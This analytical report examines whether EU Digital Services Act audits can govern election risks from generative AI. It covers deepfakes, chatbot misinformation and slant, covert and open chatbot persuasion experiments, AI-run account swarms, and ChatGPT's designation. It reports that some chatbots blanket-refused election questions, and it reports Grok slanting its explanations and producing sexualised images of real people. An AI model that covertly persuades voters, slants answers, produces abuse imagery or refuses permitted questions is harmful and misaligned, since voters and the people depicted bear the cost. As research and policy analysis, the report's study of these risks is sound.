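# Can audits of large online platforms govern the election risks of generative AI?

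## The Digital Services Act's yearly risk cycle and the two election threats

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union regulation on online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces, web hosts and search engines. It entered into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Many of its rules, such as those on how a user can challenge the removal of a post, apply to services of every size. Stricter rules apply only to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as very large. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counted 28 designated services after the Commission added three on 31 August 2026. One of the three, ChatGPT, was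 the first chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

The Commission supervises the very large services itself and leaves smaller ones to national authorities. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the Commission's tools in order of severity: it can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings of a breach, and finally decide that a breach occurred and impose a fine. A company can avoid that last step by offering commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. *A guide to the Digital Services Act*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes the law's aim as ending an era in which technology companies in effect regulated themselves. It also stresses that the law does not tell platforms which lawful posts to take down. This matters for elections because misleading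 political posts are often legal, so the Commission has to look at how a platform runs its systems, and seldom at whether a particular post should have stayed up.

The duties of very large services follow a yearly cycle. Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a company must identify and assess the systemic risks in its service every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Systemic risks are large-scale risks to society from the service's design, functioning or use. The Act puts them into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to people's health and safety, including that of minors; and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", along with public security.

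Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article lists eleven examples, from changing the recommender system (the software that decides which items each user sees) to marking deepfakes, but a company may choose others.

Under Article 37, an independent firm chosen and paid by the company checks at least once a year whether the company complied with the DSA, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. KPMG, EY and Deloitte all do this work, according to Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Doing Audits Right?*, treats the company's own assessment and the outside audit as two halves of one auditing process. Either of the last two opinions comes with recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt a written reply, the audit implementation report. It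 may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken. Article 42 gives the company three months from receipt of the audit report to publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and the reply. It may redact confidential passages in the public versions, but the Commission still gets the full text.

### One clip, thirteen months

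Plaza, an invented video app, has 50 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission notifies Plaza of its designation on 1 April 2025, and the duties start four months later. On 2 October 2025, three days before a national election in one member state, someone uploads a fake audio clip, made with a generative AI tool, in which a candidate appears to discuss buying votes. Within the hour, several hundred accounts controlled by one group like and repost the clip. The recommender system ranks it higher as the likes arrive, and two million people hear it. Plaza labels the clip on 7 October, two days after the vote.

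The rules for the audit calendar are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the rulebook for auditors. The first audited period begins on the day the duties start, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that day. If everyone uses the full time allowed, Plaza's calendar looks like this:

| Date | Step | Months after the clip |
|---|---|---|
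| 1 April 2025 | The Commission notifies Plaza | – |
| 1 August 2025 | Duties start; first risk assessment due; first audited period begins | – |
| 2 October 2025 | The fake clip goes up | 0 |
| 31 May 2026 | First audited period ends (assumed) | 8 |
| 1 August 2026 | First audit report due; second risk assessment due | 10 |
| 1 September 2026 | Plaza's reply to the audit due | 11 |
| 1 November 2026 | Last day for publication | 13 |

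Only the end of the audited period is a guess, because the rulebook allows any end date that leaves the auditor time to finish. A ten-month period seems realistic, since the second audit of the social network X covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025).

The wait could be shorter or longer than thirteen months, depending on when the clip appeared. If it had appeared on 31 May 2026, the last day the first audit covers, the public could have read about it five months later. A clip from 1 June 2026 would fall to the second audit. That report is due by 1 August 2027, and Plaza could wait until 1 November 2027 to publish it, seventeen months after the clip appeared. A company that acted quickly could shorten all of these waits, but the deadlines do not move forward when an election is near.

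Real services have followed a similar timetable. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the audit reports, the first 19 services were designated in April 2023, had to comply from August 2023, and had audit reports due between 28 August and 4 September 2024. Publication was due that November (Agence Europe, *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports*, 2024), so the oldest events in those audits were about fifteen months old by then. The self-assessments are no more current. TikTok's 2026 figures on AI-generated videos cover 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026), so the oldest were well over a year old when published.

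The risk assessment that bears on the October election is the one Plaza finished by August 2025, since it shows whether the company anticipated cloned voices. But the European Commission only encourages companies to publish their first-year assessment. They must publish the latest one, even when its period does not match the audited period. So in November 2026 a reader may find an assessment that Plaza wrote with the clip in mind, next to an audit of the months when the earlier version was in force. This problem mostly fades after the first year, because each assessment eventually becomes public.

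The Commission itself does not have to wait thirteen months. It receives each risk assessment soon after the company completes it and can ask for the supporting documents, which the company must keep for at least three years. Under Article 40, it can also demand the data it needs to check compliance. It could write to Plaza the morning after the vote. On 19 November 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, was still discussing an incidents protocol for urgent cases outside the yearly cycle.

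### Two threats and three stages

The Plaza clip combines two threats that can also occur separately.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, including chatbots. It threatens elections through content, like the cloned voice, or through conversation, as when a voter asks a chatbot where the parties stand on pensions and gets a wrong or slanted answer. Coordinated amplification is the use of many accounts, automated or run by people acting together, to make content look more popular than it is. The content can be made entirely by humans and even be true, but people are deceived about its popularity.

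The European Commission treats the two threats together. It first issued election guidelines for very large services in 2024 and began consulting on a revision in November 2026. The description of its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists generative AI and information manipulation as the risks to address. The Board expects the Commission to adopt the new version before the end of 2026.

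Each threat does its damage through some part of a sequence in which someone makes content, the content spreads, and people believe it or act on it. What a regulator can do under the DSA differs greatly from stage to stage.

The law has only weak control over the making stage. It covers intermediaries, and its recitals (the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and explain their purpose) define an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and also disseminates it to the public at their request. Software that clones a voice on somebody's laptop does neither. The law does reach a generator inside a very large service. If Plaza added its own AI video tool, the tool would be part of the service's design, and Plaza would have to assess it before launch if it was likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation*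 (2023), an earlier publication of the audit rulebook with an explanatory memorandum, lists features that rely on generative models among the things an auditor should analyse.

The law applies most strongly to how content spreads. A company must examine how its recommender system, its moderation, its advertising system and the enforcement of its own terms influence each risk. It must also analyse "intentional manipulation" of the service, including inauthentic or automated use. The Digital Services Act lists fake accounts and bots in a recital as ways this happens. This description fits coordinated amplification almost exactly, and it lets a regulator act on how accounts behave without judging the opinions they push.

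One of the example measures covers the cloned voice by calling for prominent marking of generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass as authentic. It does not cover text, so a thousand AI-written comments under a candidate's video would fall only under the general duty to reduce risks. Clips passed between closed groups also largely fall outside the definition of a platform, because the recitals do not count sharing within a group as public dissemination when a person decides who gets in.

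The last stage is effect. Article 34 defines the election risk by its effects, but no article gives anyone a means of influencing what voters believe. Because Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects, a company has to deal with a harm that it could reasonably have expected. Without that word, the Commission might have to prove that Plaza's clip changed votes, which is close to impossible. The drawback is that the assessment of effect can remain a matter of judgement, with a company rating its own election risk without having measured any effect on voters.

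This scheme fits chatbot conversations badly. A chatbot's answer reaches the voter directly, so no recommender system ranks it, no crowd of accounts amplifies it, and nobody else sees it. The DSA's strongest tools therefore have nothing to act on unless the chatbot itself belongs to a very large service. This makes conversations harder for the law to address than faked clips, although the clips get more attention.

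### Detecting bad handling and improving it

DSA audits would govern these threats in a weak sense if they could detect that a platform handles them badly, and in a strong sense if they could make the platform handle them better.

To detect a breach, as the weak form requires, an auditor needs a standard as well as evidence. An auditor with access to Plaza's logs can establish that the label took five days. It is harder to establish whether five days is a breach, because the DSA sets no time limit and Article 35 requires only reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The election guidelines could supply part of the standard, because under the rulebook auditors must take Commission guidelines into account when they analyse the risk of a wrong opinion. It would be a good sign if an audit criticised a platform's election measures before journalists or the Commission had exposed the failure.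 If well-run and badly run platforms got the same opinion, the answer to the weak question would be no.

The strong form requires more steps. The auditor must find the fault, and then either the company must fix it or the Commission must step in, since Plaza can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons. The audit appears long after the October election, so any improvement it prompts can only benefit a later one. Audits arguably work earlier too, because a company that expects an outsider to check its logs may behave better from the start. That effect would be very hard to see from published documents.

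In 2023, the European Commission predicted in the memorandum to the rulebook that publication would bring "a step-change in the transparency and accountability" of these companies. But one of the recitals that follow calls audits "one among several sources of information" for regulators, a much smaller role that is closer to the weak form.

The early record gives some reason for caution about both. Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) found from the regulators' first yearly overview of the risks that regulators still depended on the companies to flag problems, and that reducing the risks was left mainly to the platforms. A year later, Scott and Jahangir noted that the third round of documents, not all of which was public by 1 December 2026, does not address whether firms keep their users safe.

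The answer matters beyond platforms because lawmakers are also writing rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of those rules also use the term "systemic risk" but define it differently. A regime in which such a developer assessed the dangers it poses and paid an outside firm to check the result would copy the DSA's model.

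## What generative AI and coordinated accounts do in elections

The fake recording in the Plaza example has a real precedent. In September 2023, supposedly leaked audio circulated in Slovakia in which a liberal candidate seemed to be plotting to buy votes. Four months later, an AI-made phone call in Joe Biden's voice urged voters in New Hampshire to stay home during the Democratic primary. *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), a review of seven European votes by the pro-democracy organisation Democracy Reporting International, includes both cases. A company that must rate its election risk also needs some idea of how many people such material reaches and whether it changes anyone's mind.

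### Fabricated images, audio and video

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed count of reach. It ran a detector over 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, collected between 24 and 29 April, around the federal election. The detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. In a test on 1,220 hand-checked images, it caught 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 1% of the real pictures, so the true share was probably around 6.6%. About half of the flagged images were satire and illustration or had nothing to do with politics. In the X sample, AI-made images drew 0.5% of all views, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%.

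Realistic scenes that could pass as news photographs were rare, but they drew more views than most other kinds of political fake. Nobody seems to have singled out the fakes for removal, since 13.8% of the X posts with AI images were gone six months later, compared with 13.0% of the others. To limit spam, the researchers left out X accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which may include the new accounts that a coordinated campaign would use.

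American figures are higher. About 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-made, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The paper itself examined websites, X posts and emails from 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. It found that detectable AI content rose significantly and that campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content did not use measurably less AI content, though those laws cover only a narrow part of what the detectors pick up.

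By October of the 2026 US midterm campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In one of them, the Senate candidate James Talarico appears to call radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) traces the video to the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm. Parties in Europe also use AI openly. Democracy Reporting International found that about 7% of the posts by party accounts of the far-right AfD on Facebook and Instagram in the 2025 German election contained AI-generated content. Much of this material therefore comes from known parties that publish it under their own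 names, which makes it a different problem from anonymous clips.

Most reviews of the 2024 elections found less AI fakery than people had feared. According to the news site CTech, deepfakes made up only 2% of misinformation in Bangladesh's January election. CTech also cites a Financial Times analysis of the corrections that users attach to posts on X. Just over 1.5% of these corrections mentioned deepfakes or AI around the British election and about 2% did on the day of the American election, compared with 7.5% around the launch of a new ChatGPT model.

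The small numbers have several explanations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examined every case in a 2024 collection by the magazine WIRED, argues that distribution is the bottleneck, because AI makes a false story cheaper to produce but does nothing to put it in front of people. Older methods of deception also work well enough. Before the Philippine midterms, fact-checkers still saw more simple manipulations than AI fakes, according to Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

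A third explanation for the quiet record of 2024 is that precautions helped. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* credited new laws and safeguards, such as Meta's rule that political advertisers disclose AI use. If they are right, that record is no reason to relax the precautions. All the reviews count fakes, posts or views, and none of them measures votes. A single believable clip released three days before a close election could do damage and hardly register in these totals.

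The totals also wouldn't count voters who stop believing real footage, a worry that Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. A politician caught on tape can then dismiss the tape as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

When someone posts a fake on a platform, the company can see who uploaded it and when, how the recommender system treated it, how many people watched it, and when a label appeared. It usually cannot tell which tool made the clip unless the tool left a mark in the file, and it has no record of what viewers believed. The Biden phone call left no such records on a social network.

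### Wrong or slanted answers from chatbots

Up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information during the 2024 general election, according to a study cited in *Polistemics* (2026). Many more people now get AI answers from search engines. In an American survey reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and two in five had already received election information from a search engine's AI summary.

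The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran the latest test of what such voters get, questioning popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the tests, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the item themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious clip may therefore come away with false confidence.

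*Polistemics* tested three leading models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Unlike earlier tests, it separated the models' own behaviour from the quality of the web pages they retrieved. The models failed in specific situations, especially when the evidence on a party's position was inconclusive, and their treatment of parties varied by model and language.

Older tests by Democracy Reporting International found more obvious mistakes. Before the 2024 European elections, the group questioned the main chatbots about voting in ten countries and ten languages. Microsoft's Copilot explained how to vote by post in France, which French voters cannot do in European elections. Another chatbot, asked in Turkish how to vote in the European elections, explained how to vote in Turkish elections instead. Some companies responded by having their chatbots refuse election questions, and refusals rose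 in a second test that year. By the February 2025 German election, accuracy had improved somewhat, but misleading answers were still more common in German than in English, and the answers covered left-wing parties' positions less fully than those of the centre-right and far right. By October 2025, Gemini and Copilot had stopped refusing election questions.

These results do not give a single error rate because each team wrote its own questions, and *Polistemics* notes that no standardised audit exists. The results also go out of date quickly, as the brief period of refusals shows.

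Chatbots may also help voters. Most people have little reason to study party programmes, since one vote almost never decides an election. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) argues that chatbots are more likely than existing voting-advice websites to reach the people who know least about politics. The study tested the quality of chatbot advice by giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters from a 2025 survey and having it recommend a party to each. A regulator that pushed companies towards blanket refusal would prevent the errors but also remove this benefit.

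A slant can come from the company's instructions as well as from the model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined "Explain this post", a button on X that asks the chatbot Grok for background on a post. They ran it on 39 posts that favoured abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, which gave 1,170 explanatory claims. When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. They then removed X's four published guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

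They could do this because X publishes the prompt and the button works on public posts. An ordinary chatbot conversation leaves no trace on any social network. The company that runs the chatbot may have the log, but an outsider can only ask the same question again, perhaps get a different answer, and guess what the voter saw.

### Persuasion in conversation

Two large studies of persuasion by chatbots appeared in December 2025. The larger, in *Science*, was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive chat.

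A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points, and xAI's Grok-3 by about 9. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6. Telling the model to pack its replies with facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, but only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Combining every technique that worked produced an estimated shift of 16 points on average and 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

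One result complicates plans to regulate a handful of large companies. The researchers built a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies from a small open model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* and summarised in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), dealt with candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less fixed, they shifted by more than 10 points. The researchers ran similar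 experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Across countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Political advertising is realistically estimated to shift vote choice by less than one percentage point, but this is not directly comparable with the change in candidate support, because someone whose support for a candidate rises by three points may still vote for the other one.

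Opinion scales may even be the wrong way to measure persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, after a chat of about seven minutes. In the second of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the chats seem to have mobilised supporters more than they converted opponents. That is still a concern in elections, where turnout matters.

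All of these experiments paid people to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people were not paid to sit through. They built a working chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Other users had the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

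Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot, the researchers estimated that the hidden campaign would shift the result by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open chat by 21. Part of the reason is that four in ten users in the hidden group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even those who did encounter it changed their opinions little. A passing mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat.

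The comparison somewhat overstates the open chat's advantage, because people answered the survey straight after it. Among users whose chats gave the model an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden effect was about 0.1, still under a third of the open one. A determined company might achieve a larger effect, because the instruction was deliberately mild and nobody had trained the model to persuade. But Velez and colleagues picked a subject on which Americans hold few firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. They also cite Anthropic's figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. This rarity limits persuasion more than misinformation, because a voter who asks only once how to vote by post can still get a wrong answer.

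Hidden persuasion leaves a pattern in a chatbot's replies, even though none of it is visible to a social network. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect it by giving a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become political. Some users also notice. People in the hidden group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports experiments in which people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was biased.

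### Networks of AI-run accounts

Both the fake clips and the hidden chatbot reached few people. Coordinated accounts are a way to reach more. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could make such accounts much more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

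The expected harm comes mainly from false consensus. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a few thousand fake accounts posing as neighbours could shift a community's views by agreeing with one another and liking one another's posts, even if none of them posted a striking falsehood.

In the best-studied earlier case, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Sceptics can cite this result, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute it to the limits of human labour, which AI removes. Which view is right depends on why so few people saw the posts. If the agency could not write enough of them, AI would help similar campaigns reach more people. If most users had no interest in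 such accounts, more posts would not help, and the danger would depend on whether AI agents can join real communities and win followers there. Nobody has yet shown that at scale.

The operations documented so far fall short of this definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. It expects mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge and AI supplies volume and translation. It mentions one state-backed campaign that produced more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility among readers. An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed the same month was also mixed in this way. According to Ahmed, its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated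 stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI detected the operation through its own service, and a social network could have seen at most the links that people shared.

Simpler networks are common in Europe. Across five elections in 2024 and 2025, Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts that posed as political parties or candidates. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them, so outsiders did at least some of the detection. The group also warns against exaggerating coordinated manipulation, which it says persists but in limited volume.

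Platforms could also tilt group opinion without fake accounts. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI tool to improve users' posts, which it later withdrew. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models the same kind of task and found that they nudged posts in a consistent direction on most of the contested topics tested, even when told to preserve the meaning. For example, the edited posts leaned towards gun control and against atheism.

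They then modelled what happens when such posts circulate. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they see from the people they follow. The weight on the original view is λ, or stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post and moves it part of the way towards a fixed point, keeping a fraction *m* of the author's opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

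final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Suppose users' average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI pulls posts towards 0.80 while keeping 80% of each author's view, and stubbornness is 0.3. One round of editing moves the average by 0.08. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average settles near 0.53, moving from leaning against to leaning slightly in favour. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the editor, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The model leaves out things real people might do, such as discounting posts that sound machine-written, so the multiplier shows how a small bias could grow but does not predict that it will.

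When a platform's own AI edits users' posts, the accounts show nothing suspicious because real people run them. The evidence is in the AI's instructions and in the differences between drafts and published posts. Fake accounts leave evidence in sign-up records, posting times and patterns of who likes whom. Detectors have mostly relied on accounts behaving too much alike, so agents that vary their slang and posting hours would be harder to detect this way.

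Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to run detectors on live traffic continuously and to open them to public audits. They concede that genuine grassroots campaigns come in sudden bursts that can look much like a swarm. A platform that set its detector too strictly in the week before a vote could silence real voters.

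## Which services are covered and which AI tools are left out

The yearly cycle applies to a company only after the Commission has designated its service. Since February 2023, online platforms and search engines have had to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. The Commission compares this number with the designation threshold of 45 million and can require the company to show how it calculated the number. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation.

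*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) explains that who counts as a user depends on the kind of service. A platform's users include everyone who sees what it shows to the public, even people who never post. A search engine's users are people who enter a query and see indexed information. The Commission must adjust the user threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% from its 2020 level. The population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

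The Commission can designate a service quickly. It designated the clothing marketplace Shein two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. ChatGPT's designation came about ten months after OpenAI reported a user figure far above the threshold. Nobody doubted the numbers, but lawyers disagreed about what kind of service a chatbot was.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Only online platforms, which publish content their users provide, and online search engines can count as very large services under the DSA. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and returns results in any format.

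A chatbot's answer doesn't fit the platform definition well, because it is written by software and goes to one person. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an earlier argument by Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot does not legally host content, since hosting means storing what users provide. The search definition fits better. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, and the definition's phrase "in any format" leaves room for a written summary instead of a list of links. A recital of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, had already covered the possibility that a chatbot could work as a search engine.

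OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. For the six months to 31 March 2026, the average was 159.1 million, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*, a news report on the designation. That is three and a half times the threshold, and more than Bing's total but well below Google Search's.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the reasoning in two sentences. ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", so it is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had already used the word "hybrid" for Shein, which sells its own clothes alongside those of outside traders. The fashion retailer Zalando does the same, and the EU's General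 Court upheld its designation in September 2025. In each case, the Commission could designate the mixed service because one part of it met a legal definition.

In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, an unnamed Commission source said ChatGPT resembled a search engine because it can send people to a website. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

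OpenAI's duties start in January 2027. Under the audit calendar, its first audit report is due a year later and may not be public until about April 2028. France elects a president in spring 2027, so voters could get the first outside audit of how ChatGPT handled that election about a year after they vote. The Commission will see OpenAI's own risk assessment much earlier.

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that the duty to assess risks before a critical launch is hard to apply to generative AI products, because developers update them constantly and there is little guidance on which updates count as critical launches. A new model could change how ChatGPT describes every party in an election without any visible change to the product. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, and its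 assessment will have to cover the advertising system too.

### Is ordinary chat a "related system"?

The 159.1 million people are users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. If a voter asks which parties want to raise the pension age, ChatGPT may look up the answer or reply from what the model learned in training. The software usually makes that choice, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it runs a search for 46% of queries. If the DSA covered only search, two voters could get the same wrong answer, one from a search and one from the model's training, and only the first would fall within OpenAI's risk assessment.

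Article 34 of the DSA could bring ordinary chat into scope, because it covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating chat as such a system. When the Commission announced the designation, it also claimed the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable, but it did not say whether chat was one.

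The main obstacle is that the DSA never defines the term. Snapchat is also an awkward precedent, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service. A company can therefore run a covered function and an uncovered one inside the same app. But Snapchat's messages pass between people, whereas ChatGPT's search answers and its other answers come from the same model, often in the same conversation, so it would be hard to assess one properly without examining the other.

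Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search, because a model's internal knowledge works much like an index. This argument is weaker than the one about related systems. The definition of a search engine's user refers to "indexed" information, and a trained model's statements usually cannot be traced to a particular website.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that even if chat is not a related system, the Commission can examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources when it searches. That would cover a slanted summary of the news, but not a long political conversation in which the model cites nothing.

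Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and can publish for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they meet the platform definition, because users supply the instructions and OpenAI makes the result public. A campaigner could publish a "neutral voting adviser" with instructions that favour one party. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must assess such a tool.

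### Grok and the reports that left it out

Grok is a chatbot added to the social network X, which is the designated service. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and bought X in March 2025. According to *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026), people can use Grok through its own website and app, in a private chat inside X, or by tagging @grok in an X post, which gets a public reply.

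In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok undressed women and children in photographs of real people when X users asked it to. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

X first responded by warning users that they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal content. It later admitted lapses in safeguards and restricted the @grok account's editing of pictures of real people. According to Yaşar, X had announced no change to the chatbot or its underlying model as of 14 January 2026.

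The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X sent it the required risk assessment before launching the features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the switch to one based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026.

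Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. X completed the first in 2023, before xAI released Grok that November, but the omission is harder to explain in the later two. In the third, X (2025) states that it assessed its service and "its related systems (including algorithmic systems)", and that it evaluates features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact. Because the report does not mention Grok, a reader cannot tell whether X examined the chatbot and judged its impact minor, or never examined it.

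Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. Yaşar reaches a similar but more cautious view. Users can use Grok inside X and post its pictures there directly, and when xAI bought X, Musk announced that the two companies would combine their data, models and staff. However, lawmakers wrote the DSA with third-party content in mind, and it is hard to apply to material that a platform generates itself.

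If Grok is outside the assessment, X only has to deal with the pictures once they appear on the platform. If Grok is a related system, X must also reduce the risk at the source, for instance by testing the model and changing what it will produce.

The AI Act could make an omission like X's worse. One of its recitals presumes that a model built into a very large service meets the Act's risk duties because the DSA's risk framework already applies. The presumption does not hold if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. It makes sense only if the platform actually assesses the model. Otherwise, the model's risks could go unassessed under both laws.

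The Grok case shows a flaw in letting a company decide what belongs to its service before it assesses the risks. A feature it leaves out gets no risk rating, so it gets no mitigation measures based on one, and the published report does not record the decision. The Commission can challenge the omission, but it opened its investigation of Grok after the images had spread.

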